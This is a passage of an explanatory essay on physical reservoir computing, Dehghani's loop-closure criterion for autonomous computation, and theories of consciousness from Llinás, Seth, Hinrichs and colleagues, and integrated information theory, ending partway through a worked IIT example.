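Xu and colleagues did close the loop, but in a simulation of nanowire networks. They trained the readout on 27,000 steps of the Lorenz system, then used each forecast as the next input. They measured forecast length in Lyapunov times, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The forecast from a network of 500 wires with 9,905 junctions stayed close to the true series for 6.3 Lyapunov times, or nearly 1,400 steps, and afterwards still reproduced the general shape of the system's motion. A sparser network with 2,119 junctions stayed close for 4.9 Lyapunov times but later drifted away from that shape, and one with almost every possible junction stayed close for only 0.7.

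These are the best results from 1,000 random networks of each kind. Forecast lengths varied widely even between networks of the same density, and the average fell as the networks became denser. On the same scale, the fibre loop's best Lorenz run lasted about 2.2 Lyapunov times and its average run 0.8. The comparison favours the nanowires, partly because their forecasts came from a program without the noise of real hardware and partly because Xu and colleagues allowed a larger error before counting a forecast as wrong.

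The program also did more than carry the output back to the network. Xu and colleagues add the latest input to the readout's weighted sum, so in an autonomous run each forecast is

ŷ(t) = ŷ(t−Δt) + (weighted sum of wire voltages)

The simulated wires supply only the change from one step to the next, which software adds to the current value it stores. If the network contributed nothing, the forecast would stay at its last value. In a hardware version, something outside the wires would still have to store the current value.

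*Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Neuromorphic Network Dynamics* (2025) also used simulation to test a memristive network on autonomous prediction of a chaotic system. The network responded best when the input voltages made as many memristors as possible use their full range. This suggests that an autonomous network needs feedback of the right size, because its own output has to keep the memristors in that range.

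Maksymov measured his solitary waves in a real film of water and describes the forecasts as free-running, but he deliberately left out the feedback from the readout to the pump. That feedback would introduce a delay, which could be longer than the film's response time. Adding an artificial delay to a simulated reservoir made its forecasts worse. Instead of using feedback, he recorded the film's response to the training signal once and did not update it during the forecast. A microcontroller combined the recorded values with the trained weights. In other tests, he drove the film with a signal that resembled the training data, such as a delayed copy or a sum of sine waves, and also got plausible results.

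Maksymov used this method to continue a sine wave and then to forecast the Mackey–Glass series after training on five or six of its oscillations. The forecast was longer than the training data and followed the general course of the series, with smaller errors than a simulated reservoir of 1,000 nodes. But the forecast was never fed back into the film. The film's waves nonlinearly transformed an external signal, and they would have died out if the pump had stopped varying.

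## When a device runs itself, is the whole loop physical?

In the fibre loop's autonomous runs, a digital chip supplied the signal that kept the light active. Whether such a device runs itself depends on which parts belong to it and what those parts do. In *Autonomous Physical Computation*, the 2026 paper on the bouncing droplet, MIT researcher Nima Dehghani proposes that a physical system computes autonomously if it has a memory, its changes of state reliably follow an abstract rule, and one of its own physical states selects what happens to it next. The last condition is called loop closure.

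### How a droplet stores and erases its path

The droplet bounces on a bath of the same liquid, which a machine shakes up and down. According to *Information stored in Faraday waves* (Eddi, Sultan and colleagues, 2011), the shaking can keep a droplet bouncing once its acceleration is comparable to gravity. The acceleration must also stay below the Faraday threshold, above which standing waves form on the surface even without a droplet.

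Just below that threshold, each landing produces a circular wave. ESPCI Paris' *A Turing machine with wave memory* contrasts this wave, which stays around the point of impact, with the ripple from a pebble. The closer the shaking is to the threshold, the longer the wave lasts. The droplet next lands on the slope of its earlier waves, and the slope pushes it sideways. It therefore travels across the bath, and physicists call it a walker.

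Dehghani describes the waves with a short equation:

H(n+1) = λ H(n) + σ ψ(n)

H(n) is the height of the wave field at bounce n, and ψ(n) is the circular wave that the bounce adds. The factor λ equals e^(−1/M), where M is the number of bounces a wave takes to fade to about 37% of its initial height. If M is 20, λ is about 0.95, and about 5% of a wave remains after 60 bounces. The wave field is therefore a fading record of the droplet's past positions.

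The sign σ is +1 or −1, depending on the droplet's timing. The droplet and the waves both repeat once every two vibrations of the bath, so a droplet that lands one vibration early or late meets troughs in place of crests.

Perrard, Labousse and colleagues, in *Experimental test of temporal reversibility in a memory-driven system*, imposed this change of timing on a walker by giving the bath a small extra jolt. The slope under the droplet then pushed it the opposite way, and it retraced its path. Its new waves had the opposite sign to the old ones and landed on top of them, gradually cancelling the record.

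Dehghani estimates that the reversal lasts about M/2 bounces, or about ten when M is 20. By then the droplet is back where it was ten bounces before the jolt, and the wave it left there is 20 bounces old. That wave has faded to 37% of its original height, so it steers the droplet weakly, and a fresh wave is too tall to cancel it exactly.

### From memory to computation

The wave field gives the walker a memory, but a bent piece of metal also keeps a record of the forces on it. Dehghani counts a process as computation only if its physical states fall into groups that follow a rule of their own:

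Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x))

Here x is the complete physical state, F is one step of the physics, Π assigns each state to its group, and G is the rule for the groups. The equation has the same form as Stepney's criterion for when a physical system computes, but with the grouping in place of an agreed translation. The grouping is a coarse-graining because it ignores differences between states in the same group.

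If a circuit turns every voltage below 0.4 volts into one above 0.8 volts at the next step, and vice versa, the low voltages can be labelled 0 and the high ones 1, and each label alone determines the next. Labelling the halves of the bath "left" and "right" does not do this for the walker. Of two droplets in the left half, one may be moving away from the middle while the other is about to cross it. They have the same label now but different labels one bounce later, because the label leaves out their velocities and their waves.

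Since real devices are noisy, Dehghani also requires the gaps between groups to exceed twice the uncertainty in the state, and each step to reach the right group with high probability. Even a device that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, if its errors are independent.

ESPCI Paris announced in 2016 that one could interpret the walker as a Turing machine, the abstract model of a general-purpose computer. *Tunable bimodal explorations of space from memory-driven deterministic dynamics* (2018) describes the waves' memory as suitable for defining such a machine. *Reversible Hardware for Acoustic Communications* (2019) equates the droplet's motions with a Turing machine's writing, storing, reading and erasing.

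Dehghani accepts that the walker does all four. But a Turing machine also needs a finite set of symbols and a table that specifies what happens for each symbol, and the experiment provided neither. At most, one can treat the reversal as an abstract operation that runs a recent stretch of path backwards, and this holds only for about half the memory time.

### Why the walker has feedback but not closure

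Suppose that a system can undergo several operations, such as an ordinary bounce or a change of timing, and let F_o be the physical change that operation o produces. In the walker experiment, people chose the operation. Closure instead requires

x(n+1) = F_o(x(n)), with o = C(y(n))

Here y(n) is the state of an internal readout, a physical part of the system, and C is the fixed way this state determines the operation. Together, the two expressions give Dehghani's formula x(n+1) = F_C(y(n))(x(n)). The rest of the system must drive the readout, and the readout must change what the system does next. A camera recording that nobody uses to control the system does not qualify as an internal readout.

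The walker does have feedback, because the droplet makes the waves and the waves steer the droplet. But this loop follows one law of motion throughout. Dehghani requires a readout that selects from at least two operations, and nothing in the loop switches between ordinary bouncing and the change of timing that erases the waves.

The readout must also cause the choice of operation. Suppose a timer jolts the bath every 50 bounces and the wave field looks much the same each time. An observer could then predict the jolts from the waves, although the waves do not cause them. To find out whether a readout selects the operation, an experimenter must change the readout and see whether the operation changes.

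The line between feedback and selection is less sharp than the formula suggests. Any closed system also follows a single fixed law, the one that combines F and C. Conversely, one could describe the slope under the walker as selecting between a push to the left and a push to the right. Dehghani can reject this description because a readout needs distinct states, like the positions of a switch, and the slope varies continuously.

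That is a reasonable demand on a computer, which needs distinguishable states. But a system may control itself just as much when the control varies smoothly. *Physical Reservoir Computing Enabled by Solitary Waves and Biologically-Inspired Nonlinear Transformation* classes a reservoir with output feedback as a self-oscillator, like the shedding vortices. The same equations fit equally well with saying that the readout selects a new drive signal at each step.

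### An eraser that triggers itself

Dehghani proposes an "autonomous eraser" as the simplest device that would pass. A detector measures the wave field's energy, using the energy of the wave from a single bounce as the unit. It switches on when the energy rises above one threshold and off only when the energy falls below a lower one, so that noise does not make it flicker. With thresholds of 10 and 6, for example, the detector stays in its current state at 8. The droplet bounces normally while the detector is off. When the detector is on, the device changes the droplet's timing so that the new waves begin to cancel the old ones.

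Taken literally, the rule changes the timing at every bounce while the detector is on, so each change would undo the one before. A working version would have to change the timing only once, when the detector switches on. The droplet would then retrace and erase part of its path, walk on with the opposite timing, and build up new waves until it triggered the next erasure.

The eraser is a design, and Dehghani suggests testing it against two other set-ups, one that delivers jolts on an outside schedule and one whose detector only records. A well-chosen schedule could produce exactly the same erasures, but the loop closes only when the detector triggers the jolts.

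The detector could be electronic. Dehghani also suggests using a second droplet, confined to a region with several stable resting places. Its position would determine what happens to the first droplet. Both versions satisfy the criterion, but with the second droplet, the readout would also be in the liquid.

### Tanks, fibre loops and programs

Dehghani classifies only the walker in detail. The verdicts in this table come from applying the criterion to other devices and are not Dehghani's. Here, each different drive signal counts as a different operation, which is the more generous reading of "selection".

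| Device | What reads the state | Does the reading set the next drive signal? | Loop closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank with a camera | Camera and program | No, the experimenter's signal drives the motors | No |
| Fibre loop with output feedback through a digital chip | Photodiode and chip | Yes | Yes, if the chip is part of the device |
| Fibre loop with an analogue readout | Analogue circuit | Only if another circuit returns the output | Only with output feedback |
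| Simulated reservoir with output feedback | Program | Yes | Yes, for the computer that runs it |

To run itself, the tank needs only a connection from its camera to its motors. If a program used each picture of the water to decide which motors to run next, the camera would become part of an internal readout.

For the fibre loop, the answer depends on where the device ends, which the formula does not specify. If x covers only the light in the fibre, every new drive signal comes from outside, but if x also covers the photodiode and the chip, the device's own state selects the signal. The wider boundary fits Dehghani's paper better, because it lists "an electronic feedback element" among the possible readouts. Antonik and colleagues also calculated the weights on a separate computer and used a signal generator as the chip's clock. Neither chose the drive signal during the run, and the clock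 only set the tempo, as the steady shaking does for the walker.

When the loop repeats a short pattern, it probably also follows an abstract rule, counting round a cycle, because each position reliably leads to the next. This is an inference from the stable output, since Antonik and colleagues did not measure how well separated the corresponding states were.

The chip puts digital arithmetic in the loop. Delay-loop reservoirs generally handle their inputs and outputs digitally, as *Modular DFR* (2023) notes, and the sampling this requires can affect autonomous behaviour. *Effect of temporal resolution on the reproduction of chaotic dynamics* (Tsuchiyama, Röhm and colleagues, 2023) found that a reservoir became worse at regenerating a chaotic series when the sampling was too coarse or too dense.

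An analogue readout avoids the arithmetic. Smerieri, Duport and colleagues built one for an optoelectronic loop and tested it in real time (*Analog readout for optical reservoir computers*, 2012). It outperformed methods without a reservoir on a standard task. *Integrated Photonic Reservoir Computing with All-Optical Readout* (2023) describes a readout that applies the weights to the light itself and sums the weighted beams by overlapping them.

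Sending such an output back is harder. In 2018 Antonik and colleagues knew of no analogue readout that could do it for their tasks. Doing so would require another circuit to hold each output steady, amplify it and multiply it by the mask. The usual training method also requires a very accurate model of the readout's components, which is nearly impossible to obtain. Antonik, Haelterman and Massar (2020), in *Online training for high-performance analogue readout layers in photonic reservoir computers*, propose adjusting the weights while the machine runs. In simulations, an analogue readout trained this way performed as well as a digital one.

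A fully analogue loop would add currents or beams together instead of operating on stored digits. The criterion applies equally to both, because either kind of readout can determine the next drive signal.

### Does a program pass too?

A simulated reservoir has a physical readout even though its nodes are numbers, because its output exists in the computer as a pattern of voltages or charges. That pattern determines what the processor calculates next. SelfAwarePatterns' blog essay *biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) describes software as a configuration of hardware. Digital hardware also meets the requirement for separate groups of states better than water or light does, because engineers design its two voltage ranges to stay apart.

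Replacing the fibre loop's parts with digital ones, one at a time, leads to the same answer. Antonik and colleagues used a digital readout, and Morozko and colleagues replaced the fibre with a digital delay. The designs in *Modular DFR* also imitate the nonlinear element digitally, which leaves no analogue part. None of these replacements breaks the loop if the output keeps returning to the input.

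The criterion therefore doesn't favour matter over simulation, but it does distinguish a running simulation from a recording. A computer playing back a stored run would show the same outputs in the same order, but changing one stored output wouldn't affect the later ones, whereas in a running simulation it would.

Loop closure is also easy to achieve. Dehghani gives the example of a controller that alternates between ordinary bouncing and the change of timing at every step. It is closed, although it only repeats a two-step cycle. Anyone who thinks the light in the fibre matters for consciousness needs a reason other than loop closure.

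### Four senses of "closed"

Every reservoir is closed to outside signals during an autonomous run. The vortices behind a cylinder in a steady flow are also closed in this sense, although nothing in the flow selects between operations.

Loop closure is different, because a system can select its own operations while it receives a signal. Ekici (2026), in *A Programmable Linear Optical Quantum Reservoir with Measurement Feedback*, studies a design of this kind, in which photons interfere in a network of adjustable optical paths and the detectors' results change some of the network's phase settings. The reservoir is meant to process time series from outside, so both its measurements and the incoming data would influence what it does.

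Self-maintenance is a stronger condition. A living cell repairs its membrane and replaces its proteins, and it falls apart if this activity stops. A fibre loop's activity does not preserve the fibre or the amplifier, and both survive when the signal stops. The walker comes a little closer, because a droplet at rest on the bath would soon merge with it, and bouncing keeps the droplet separate. But a machine drives the bouncing by shaking the bath, and the droplet does nothing to keep that machine running.

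Finally, a system can be closed to energy. Physicists call such a system isolated if it also exchanges no matter. No device described here is closed to energy. The fibre loop needs power for its light source, amplifier and chip, memristors need a voltage or light, and a simulated reservoir needs a powered computer.

Power and signal can even arrive by the same route. The jolt that reversed the walking droplet came through the same bath whose shaking kept it bouncing. Because the shaking was steady, the jolt determined when the droplet turned back.

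## What do theories that treat the brain as a closed system require?

The idea that the brain generates its own activity, which the senses only modulate, grew out of research on walking. In the early twentieth century, many physiologists followed William James in thinking of the nervous system as a set of reflexes, in which sensation drives every movement. In 1911 Thomas Graham Brown found that animals could still produce an organised gait after the sensory pathways from their legs to the spinal cord were cut. He concluded that circuits in the spinal cord generate the rhythm of walking by themselves. Sensory input can reset the rhythm, for example to keep the animal from falling on slippery ground, but walking does not depend on it.

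The neuroscientists Rodolfo Llinás and Denis Paré extended this idea to consciousness in 1991. They concluded that waking and rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, are fundamentally the same state. In both, activity circulates between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. When a dreamer wakes, this activity continues, and the main difference is that sensory signals begin to constrain it.

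Llinás, in *I of the Vortex* (2001), compares the brain to the heart, which also keeps its own rhythm. He supports this view with prosopagnosia, a disorder caused by brain damage. People who have it can see the parts of a face but can't recognise the whole, and the people in their dreams have no faces either. This suggests that the brain uses the same machinery to see a face and to dream one.

### Three kinds of evidence

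Llinás and Paré's first argument is anatomical. From a review of studies of the thalamus and cortex, they concluded that only a minor part of the connections carry signals directly from the senses. The rest serve internal activity, which could in principle run with or without sensory input. But the number of connections does not measure their influence. In the equation for the fibre loop, the outside signal enters through a single term, and its effect depends on the size of the coefficient b. A few strong connections from the eye could likewise dominate a cell with many weak ones from elsewhere. The anatomy shows that the circuit has the wiring to run by itself, but not how much it does so when a person is awake.

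Single neurons provide a second line of evidence. *Intrinsic electrical properties of mammalian neurons and CNS function* (Llinás, 2014) describes cells that can fire, or at least keep their voltage oscillating, without signals from other cells. A thalamic neuron can fire about ten times a second this way. After each spike, potassium flows out of the cell and makes its interior more negative for about 70 milliseconds. Sodium leaking in then raises the voltage until the cell fires again. Other voltages produce other rhythms, including one near 40 hertz (cycles per second) in the fine branches of thalamic cells. Certain inhibitory cells in the cortex of guinea pigs oscillate at 30 to 45 hertz.

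Llinás proposes that these cells form a loop. Thalamic cells excite the inhibitory cells, which briefly silence the cortex's main output cells about 40 times a second. The output cells fire on the rebound and excite the thalamus again.

In most of these recordings, the experimenter started the oscillation by passing a steady current into the cell, although some cells oscillated spontaneously. The injected current does not weaken the case much, because a steady current has no rhythm to pass on. Similarly, the cylinder in a steady stream sheds vortices at a rate that is not present in the stream. Llinás also concludes that patterns from the senses are only "a small modulatory component" of the brain's activity, but recordings from isolated cells can't establish that because they leave out the senses.

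Llinás and Urs Ribary tested the idea on whole human brains in 1993 by recording the magnetic fields around the heads of five adults. They found strong 40-hertz activity in waking and REM sleep, and much less in deep sleep. When they played a sound during waking, it reset the rhythm, so that it started again from the same point in its cycle each time. Researchers can detect this by averaging many recordings lined up with the sound, because the waves largely cancel unless they are in step. In REM sleep they found the rhythm but no reset, as Llinás and Paré's theory predicts.

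### Later recordings of sleep

More recent studies complicate this result. In the slow waves of deep sleep, cortical cells alternate between active periods, called Up states, and silent ones. According to the review *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks*, fast synchronised oscillations also occur during Up states. Mircea Steriade and colleagues therefore suggested that such oscillations are a general feature of cells at a raised voltage rather than specific to waking. If so, a 40-hertz rhythm alone can't distinguish a conscious brain from an unconscious one.

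Waking and REM sleep also differ more than Llinás and Paré thought. The study *Human Rapid Eye Movement Sleep Shows Local Increases in Low-Frequency Oscillations* compared the two using 256 scalp electrodes on 12 volunteers, and repeated the analysis on 33 other people. Activity between 8 and 20 hertz was weaker across the whole scalp in REM sleep than in restful waking, while slow activity was stronger in some central and rear regions. These frequencies are well below 40 hertz, so the finding doesn't contradict the 40-hertz rhythm reported in 1993, but it is evidence against calling the two states equivalent.

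The sleeping brain also responds to sensory input. In *40 Hz visual stimulation during sleep evokes neuronal gamma activity*, 30 people received light flickering at 40 hertz through their closed eyelids. The flicker raised 40-hertz activity in waking, REM sleep and non-REM sleep, though less in sleep. This does not directly contradict the 1993 result, because a flicker can produce a response at its own frequency without resetting a rhythm that the brain generates. The flicker response also fits a theory in which the senses have less influence during dreams, as long as "closed" does not mean receiving no sensory input.

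### Activity is not enough

Llinás does not identify consciousness with self-generated activity as such. In *I of the Vortex* he points out that the brain keeps working under anaesthesia and during a major epileptic seizure, when a person is aware of nothing. He reserves the word "mind" for states in which the brain generates sensorimotor images. When the middle of the back itches, for example, the brain combines the relevant signals into one state that includes the itch's location and an urge to scratch it, and that takes account of what the body is doing at the time. A dream also qualifies, although the brain then draws on memory and its own workings.

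Llinás thinks animals that move evolved these internal images of the world because they need to predict what they will meet. In his account, perception is the comparison of these images with incoming signals.

In his remarks on machines, Llinás writes that calling the brain hardware and the mind software is "totally misleading", because the two are intertwined in the neurons themselves. The philosopher Andrew Bailey, in a 2001 review of the book, explains that many cognitive scientists take the mind to be an abstract property of the brain, as a program is of a computer. Llinás, by Bailey's account, instead builds conscious states out of the biological properties of individual neurons, which are in that sense "proto-conscious". In an interview for NOVA's *The Electric Brain*, Llinás says that probably all forms of life with a nervous system are conscious.

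None of this rules out a conscious machine. If hardware and software are inseparable in a neuron, nobody can extract the mind from the brain as a program, but that does not mean only neurons can produce a mind. To show that, Llinás would need to explain which properties of neurons matter, and Bailey objects that the book does not. Llinás never makes clear why a 40-hertz oscillation should produce experience when a 25-hertz one does not.

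### Three systems running without input

Three examples of self-sustained activity in a reservoir show what each part of this theory contributes: the fibre loop of Antonik and colleagues repeating a pattern of 12 numbers, a software network such as Jaeger's playing a melody through output feedback, and a flow that sheds vortices behind a cylinder.

All three run without a varying outside signal. The theory requires that the activity would continue if outside signals stopped, and that these signals adjust the activity while they last. It can't require the absence of such signals, because a waking brain receives them all the time and is conscious.

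The echo state property is close to the opposite of what Llinás's closed-system view requires, because it means that a reservoir's state depends only on its input history, as in the reflex picture he rejects. The vortex-shedding flow lacks this property, since a weak input influences the vortices without determining their timing. In this respect, the flow is a better model of the brain as Llinás describes it than most devices built to compute.

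The fibre loop and the software network can behave in a similar way, but only if the designer mixes the outside signal with the fed-back output. One way is to send the reservoir

y(n−1) + k [ u(n) − y(n−1) ]

where y(n−1) is its own last output, u(n) is the outside signal, and k is a number between 0 and 1. With k = 0 the reservoir runs on its own output. With k = 1 it receives only the outside signal. If the reservoir's output is 0.50, the true value is 0.60 and k is 0.1, it receives 0.51, its own prediction with a small correction. Turning k down is then a crude counterpart of falling asleep and starting to dream. The formula works equally well in a program and in a chip attached to a fibre.

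The systems group differently if the test is intrinsic oscillation. Llinás's neurons can oscillate individually, and the thalamocortical loop builds on their rhythms. The fibre loop and Jaeger's network stay active only as whole circuits that include the readout. The vortices need no readout, but no small parcel of water oscillates by itself. A stricter reading that required every element to be active alone would exclude all three, but it would be easy to satisfy. An electronic oscillator satisfies it, and so does a single simulated sine node that alternates between a positive and a negative value.

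Hardware and software do differ here. In an electronic oscillator, a voltage rises and falls. In the simulated node, a stored number changes sign, and nothing in the computer has to swing back and forth in the same way. Someone who holds that consciousness is a particular kind of electrical activity could say that only the electronic oscillation counts. But then a physical reservoir would also need the right kind of electrical activity, and water and light have none.

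The most important requirement in Llinás's theory is a model of the world, because this separates dreaming from a seizure. The vortices don't meet it, because nothing in the flow represents anything outside it. The fibre loop hardly meets it with a pattern of 12 random numbers, but it comes closer when it continues the Lorenz system, because it then generates plausible behaviour of something outside itself. A program can do the same, as the simulated nanowire networks of Xu and colleagues do, so this requirement does not favour hardware.

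These models still lack most of what Llinás describes. They have no body to move and no purpose that a good forecast would serve, and they don't combine sight, sound and touch into one state. Adding these features would make a physical or software system more complex, but it wouldn't give the physical one any special claim to consciousness. The only requirement in Llinás's work that might exclude software is that the activity come from living neurons, which would also exclude the fibre loop and the flow.

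### Living systems

The heart keeps its own rhythm, and that rhythm also pumps blood to the heart's own muscle, which would die without it. Some theorists think a conscious system must keep itself in existence in this way, as well as generate its own activity.

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, questions the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Seth thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely along current lines of development, but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

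Functionalists reply that life may be only the means by which a brain keeps running. On this view, a brain needs metabolism as a computer needs a power supply, which is not part of the calculation. Biological naturalists can answer that energy supply and signalling are harder to separate in a neuron. Each spike slightly reduces the differences in sodium and potassium concentration across the cell's membrane, and the cell uses energy to restore them. The cell also has to keep these same ions in balance to survive. But this does not show that an artificial neuron with a separate battery would lack anything that matters for consciousness.

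Another reply is that a patient whose breathing, circulation and kidney function depend on machines can be fully conscious, so consciousness does not require a person to maintain their whole body. Seth could still be right if the relevant self-maintenance takes place in the brain's cells, which go on repairing themselves. But this narrower view needs an explanation of why cellular repair matters for experience, given that liver cells also repair themselves.

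Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a related position, biological computationalism, in a 2025 paper. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the view that in self-organising systems "the algorithm is the substrate". On this view, molecular processes directly affect the behaviour of the whole system, so no clean boundary separates the computation from the matter that performs it. Digital computers have such a boundary because they are designed so that small disturbances in a chip's voltages don't affect the program.

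This proposal distinguishes some physical reservoirs from their simulations. In a nanowire network, a few silver atoms that complete a filament can redirect current through distant junctions. In a simulation of the network, a number in the program plays that role, and the atoms of the computer's chip have no comparable influence. The fibre loop is an intermediate case, since noise in the light affects its forecasts but a digital chip calculates the output. But small disturbances also determine the timing of vortices in a stream, so a link between scales can't be sufficient for consciousness. The proposal needs the link to serve some further purpose, such as keeping the system alive.

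### Five criteria and a cloud of dust

Hinrichs and colleagues try to state the physical conditions for this kind of self-maintenance without assuming biology. Their example is a dusty plasma, a gas of charged particles that contains fine dust grains. The grains pick up charge and repel one another. Ions streaming past them rearrange the charge around each grain, which can produce an attraction at intermediate distances, and the grains may then form strings or helices. The strings channel the stream that holds them together, and if it stops, the grains drift apart.

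Hinrichs and colleagues do not claim that the plasma is alive or conscious. They claim that any candidate for life or consciousness must meet five conditions, and that the plasma meets them:

- Energy throughput: usable energy flows into the system at or above some minimum rate.
- Entropy production: the system's processes are irreversible and release entropy into its surroundings.
- Organisational closure: the system's own past predicts its future much better than its surroundings do.
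- Information maintenance: the flow of energy makes the system's next state more predictable than it would be without the flow.
- Regulated noise sensitivity: noise changes the system's organisation to a limited degree, without destroying it.

The third condition differs from loop closure, since the system need not select among operations. Hinrichs and colleagues define a measure for it, which can be written

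K = [ A / (B + ε) ] × (1 − e^(−C/ε))

A is the information that the system's present state carries about its next state, and B is the information that the surroundings carry about that next state. C is the information that the system and its surroundings share at the same moment, and ε is a small constant. With A = 2 bits, B = 0.1, C = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, K is about 9.9. The last factor excludes isolated systems. For example, a sealed crystal's present state perfectly predicts its future, but the crystal shares no information with its surroundings, so C and K are both zero.

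Surroundings that never change carry no information, so the formula also gives C = 0 for autonomous runs such as vortices in a perfectly steady stream, a fibre loop on constant power, or a plasma under a constant drive. In practice the drive always fluctuates a little, but K would then depend on those fluctuations, which have nothing to do with what keeps the system going.

Information maintenance, the fourth condition, is the rate at which a system's state becomes unpredictable without the energy flow, minus the rate with it. A hard drive scores about zero because it keeps its data in either case. The plasma should score well because its grains wander at random when the drive stops. A fibre loop without power goes dark, which is easy to predict, so its score would be near zero or below even though it would have lost all the information it held.

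Hinrichs and colleagues tested three of the measures on models of two patterns whose classification seemed clear. In the first, a model of convection, heat imposes rolls on a fluid. In the second, two reacting chemicals form spots that drift, divide and sustain themselves. Hinrichs and colleagues compared the two using one number, the variation of the pattern across space, and had registered in advance how they expected the two to differ.

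Two of the three measures separated convection from the self-maintaining pattern in the wrong direction. Information maintenance was 0.69 for convection and −0.69 for the self-maintaining pattern, and the response to noise was 0.55 and 1.07 respectively. The closure measure, expressed as the share of prediction due to the system's own past, was 0.948 against 0.988, a small difference that Hinrichs and colleagues consider confounded. They conclude that a single number tracks how active a pattern is and can't detect closure, and they don't claim to have measured a separation. Counting connected pieces did separate the two patterns, with about 64 for convection and 192 for the self-maintaining pattern, but they acknowledge that being made of many small pieces is not the same as closure.

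A poor choice of observable may well explain the result. Still, the criteria have not yet classified two textbook cases, and both were simulations, which on their account cannot have physical closure. They report no closure value for the plasma either. The claim that the plasma meets the conditions rests on earlier experiments and, for the noise condition, on such behaviour being physically possible in general. As Hinrichs and colleagues stress, laboratory plasmas also depend on an outside voltage and gas flow, so the dust, like the fibre loop, does not maintain its own energy supply.

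### Does it matter that a simulation can be paused?

The argument that Hinrichs and colleagues consider "philosophically decisive" does not depend on any of these measurements. If an experimenter cuts off the plasma's energy, its structures dissolve at once, whereas a simulation of it can stop for a year and continue from the same state. Hinrichs and colleagues take this to show that the plasma, unlike the simulation, has something to lose.

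Some physical reservoirs share this feature with the plasma. When a fibre loop loses power, its light is gone within microseconds, and vortices die out in still water. But the dye in the dragonfly-wing chip and the conductance of long-lasting memristors persist without power, so those reservoirs can pause even though they are just as physical.

The state of a running program is less durable than the argument suggests. Most computers hold working data as electric charges that leak away unless the machine refreshes them. If the power fails, the state of the simulation is lost, as the light in the fibre is. A user can pause a program only by keeping the memory powered or copying its contents to a disk. So the contrast between the simulation and the fibre depends on how a system stores its state and whether someone can copy it. The computer also draws power and gives off heat while the program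 runs, so it meets the conditions on energy and entropy.

Living things can pause too. Biologists freeze nematode worms, including their nervous systems, and revive them later. For some heart operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient wakes up afterwards. Being able to survive the pause does not make the worm or the patient any less alive before it, so we can infer little about what happens in a system while it runs from its ability to stop.

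Hinrichs and colleagues take a related but better argument from Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind. When a program simulates a cell that repairs its membrane, the computer moves from step to step because voltages cross thresholds. If the simulated membrane breaks, the simulated cell falls apart, but the computer runs as well as before. Repairing its membrane helps a real cell survive, whereas the simulated repair makes no difference to the survival of the computer that performs it.

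This is a real difference between a cell and its simulation, and it does not depend on whether anyone can pause the simulation. But it gives little support to physical reservoirs, because the light in a fibre loop has no effect on whether the loop survives. It also does not exclude every program. A simulated reservoir could control its own computer's power supply and call for repairs, so that a bad output would shut it down. Lerchner argues that the sensors and motors of such a robot do not give its program's symbols any meaning of their own, since an outside designer still decides what they stand for. That objection is about meaning, and it would apply even if the robot's survival depended on every step. If survival is the requirement, a program that keeps its own computer running comes closer to meeting it than a fibre loop does.

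## Why do causal-structure theories treat a machine and its simulation differently?

A program that keeps its own computer running might meet a requirement for self-maintenance, but in causal-structure theories, consciousness depends on how the computer's physical parts affect one another. Those parts are transistors, which are wired the same way whether the program simulates nanowires or the weather. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, expresses this idea mathematically.

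### From experience to physical units

IIT starts from experience and works towards physics. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list five properties that they consider true of every experience: it exists for the one who has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has a structure. Someone who wakes up and sees a bed against a white wall sees one scene, not separate left and right halves, and the scene leaves out the wall behind their head.

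IIT then gives each property a physical counterpart. According to the theory, to exist physically is to affect things and be affected by them. A conscious system must therefore affect itself in a specific way, as a whole, with definite borders and a structure. This step, which Albantakis and colleagues call an "inference to a good explanation", is not a proof, yet all of IIT's conclusions about machines depend on it. A reader can agree that every experience is unified but doubt that its unity consists in causal relations between parts.

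The calculation needs a model of the system as a set of units, each with at least two states, and a table giving the probability of each next state after each present state. To get these probabilities, an experimenter must set the units to each possible state in turn and record what follows. Observation alone could mislead, since two patches of water may move together only because one motor shakes both. Units outside the system stay fixed in their current states.

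The first quantity measures how strongly the present state determines a particular next state:

ii = p log₂(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability of that next state given the present one, and p₀ is its average probability over all possible starting states. The logarithm is large if the present state makes the next one much more likely than p₀. The factor p lowers the result if the system could easily end up in a different state. The analyst uses the next state that gives the highest value. For causes, the calculation goes from the present state back to the earlier state that best accounts for it.

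The second quantity shows whether the system acts as a whole. The analyst divides the units into parts and replaces the signals between the parts with random ones. A cut can block the signals into a part, the signals out of it, or both. The loss is

φ = p log₂(p / p_cut)

where p_cut is the probability of the same next state after the cut. The system's integrated information is the loss from the least damaging cut, on the cause side or the effect side, whichever is smaller. To compare cuts of different sizes, the analyst divides each loss by the number of connections that the cut could sever. Without this step, splitting off a single unit would nearly always look least damaging.

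*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) shows how a weak connection lowers integrated information (φ) relative to intrinsic information (ii). φ was 48% of ii in a symmetrical network of four units, but 10% in a network of three strongly linked units with a fourth loosely attached.

Finally, the analyst calculates φ for every possible set of units. The set with the highest value is a complex. The analyst excludes every set that overlaps it, then repeats the search among the remaining units. According to IIT, only a complex can be conscious, so a system that looks like one machine may contain many tiny candidates for consciousness and no large one.

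### Two units that copy each other

The smallest interesting case has two units, A and B, each either on or off. At every step, each unit takes the other's previous state. The notation 10 means A is on and B is off.

From 10 the pair always goes to 01, so p = 1. If an experimenter started the pair equally often in each of its four states, 01 would follow a quarter of the time, so p₀ = 0.25. The intrinsic information on the effect side is log₂(1/0.25) = 2. Only 01 could have led to 10, so the cause side also gives 2.

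Suppose a coin toss replaces the signal from B to A. B still switches on, but A switches off only half the time. The probability of 01 falls to 0.5, and the loss is log₂(1/0.5) = 1. Replacing both signals lowers the probability to 0.25, and the loss is 2. The loss per connection is 1 in both cases, because the first cut severs one connection and the second severs two. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the cut with the larger total loss, which gives φ = 2. The opposite rule would halve the result.

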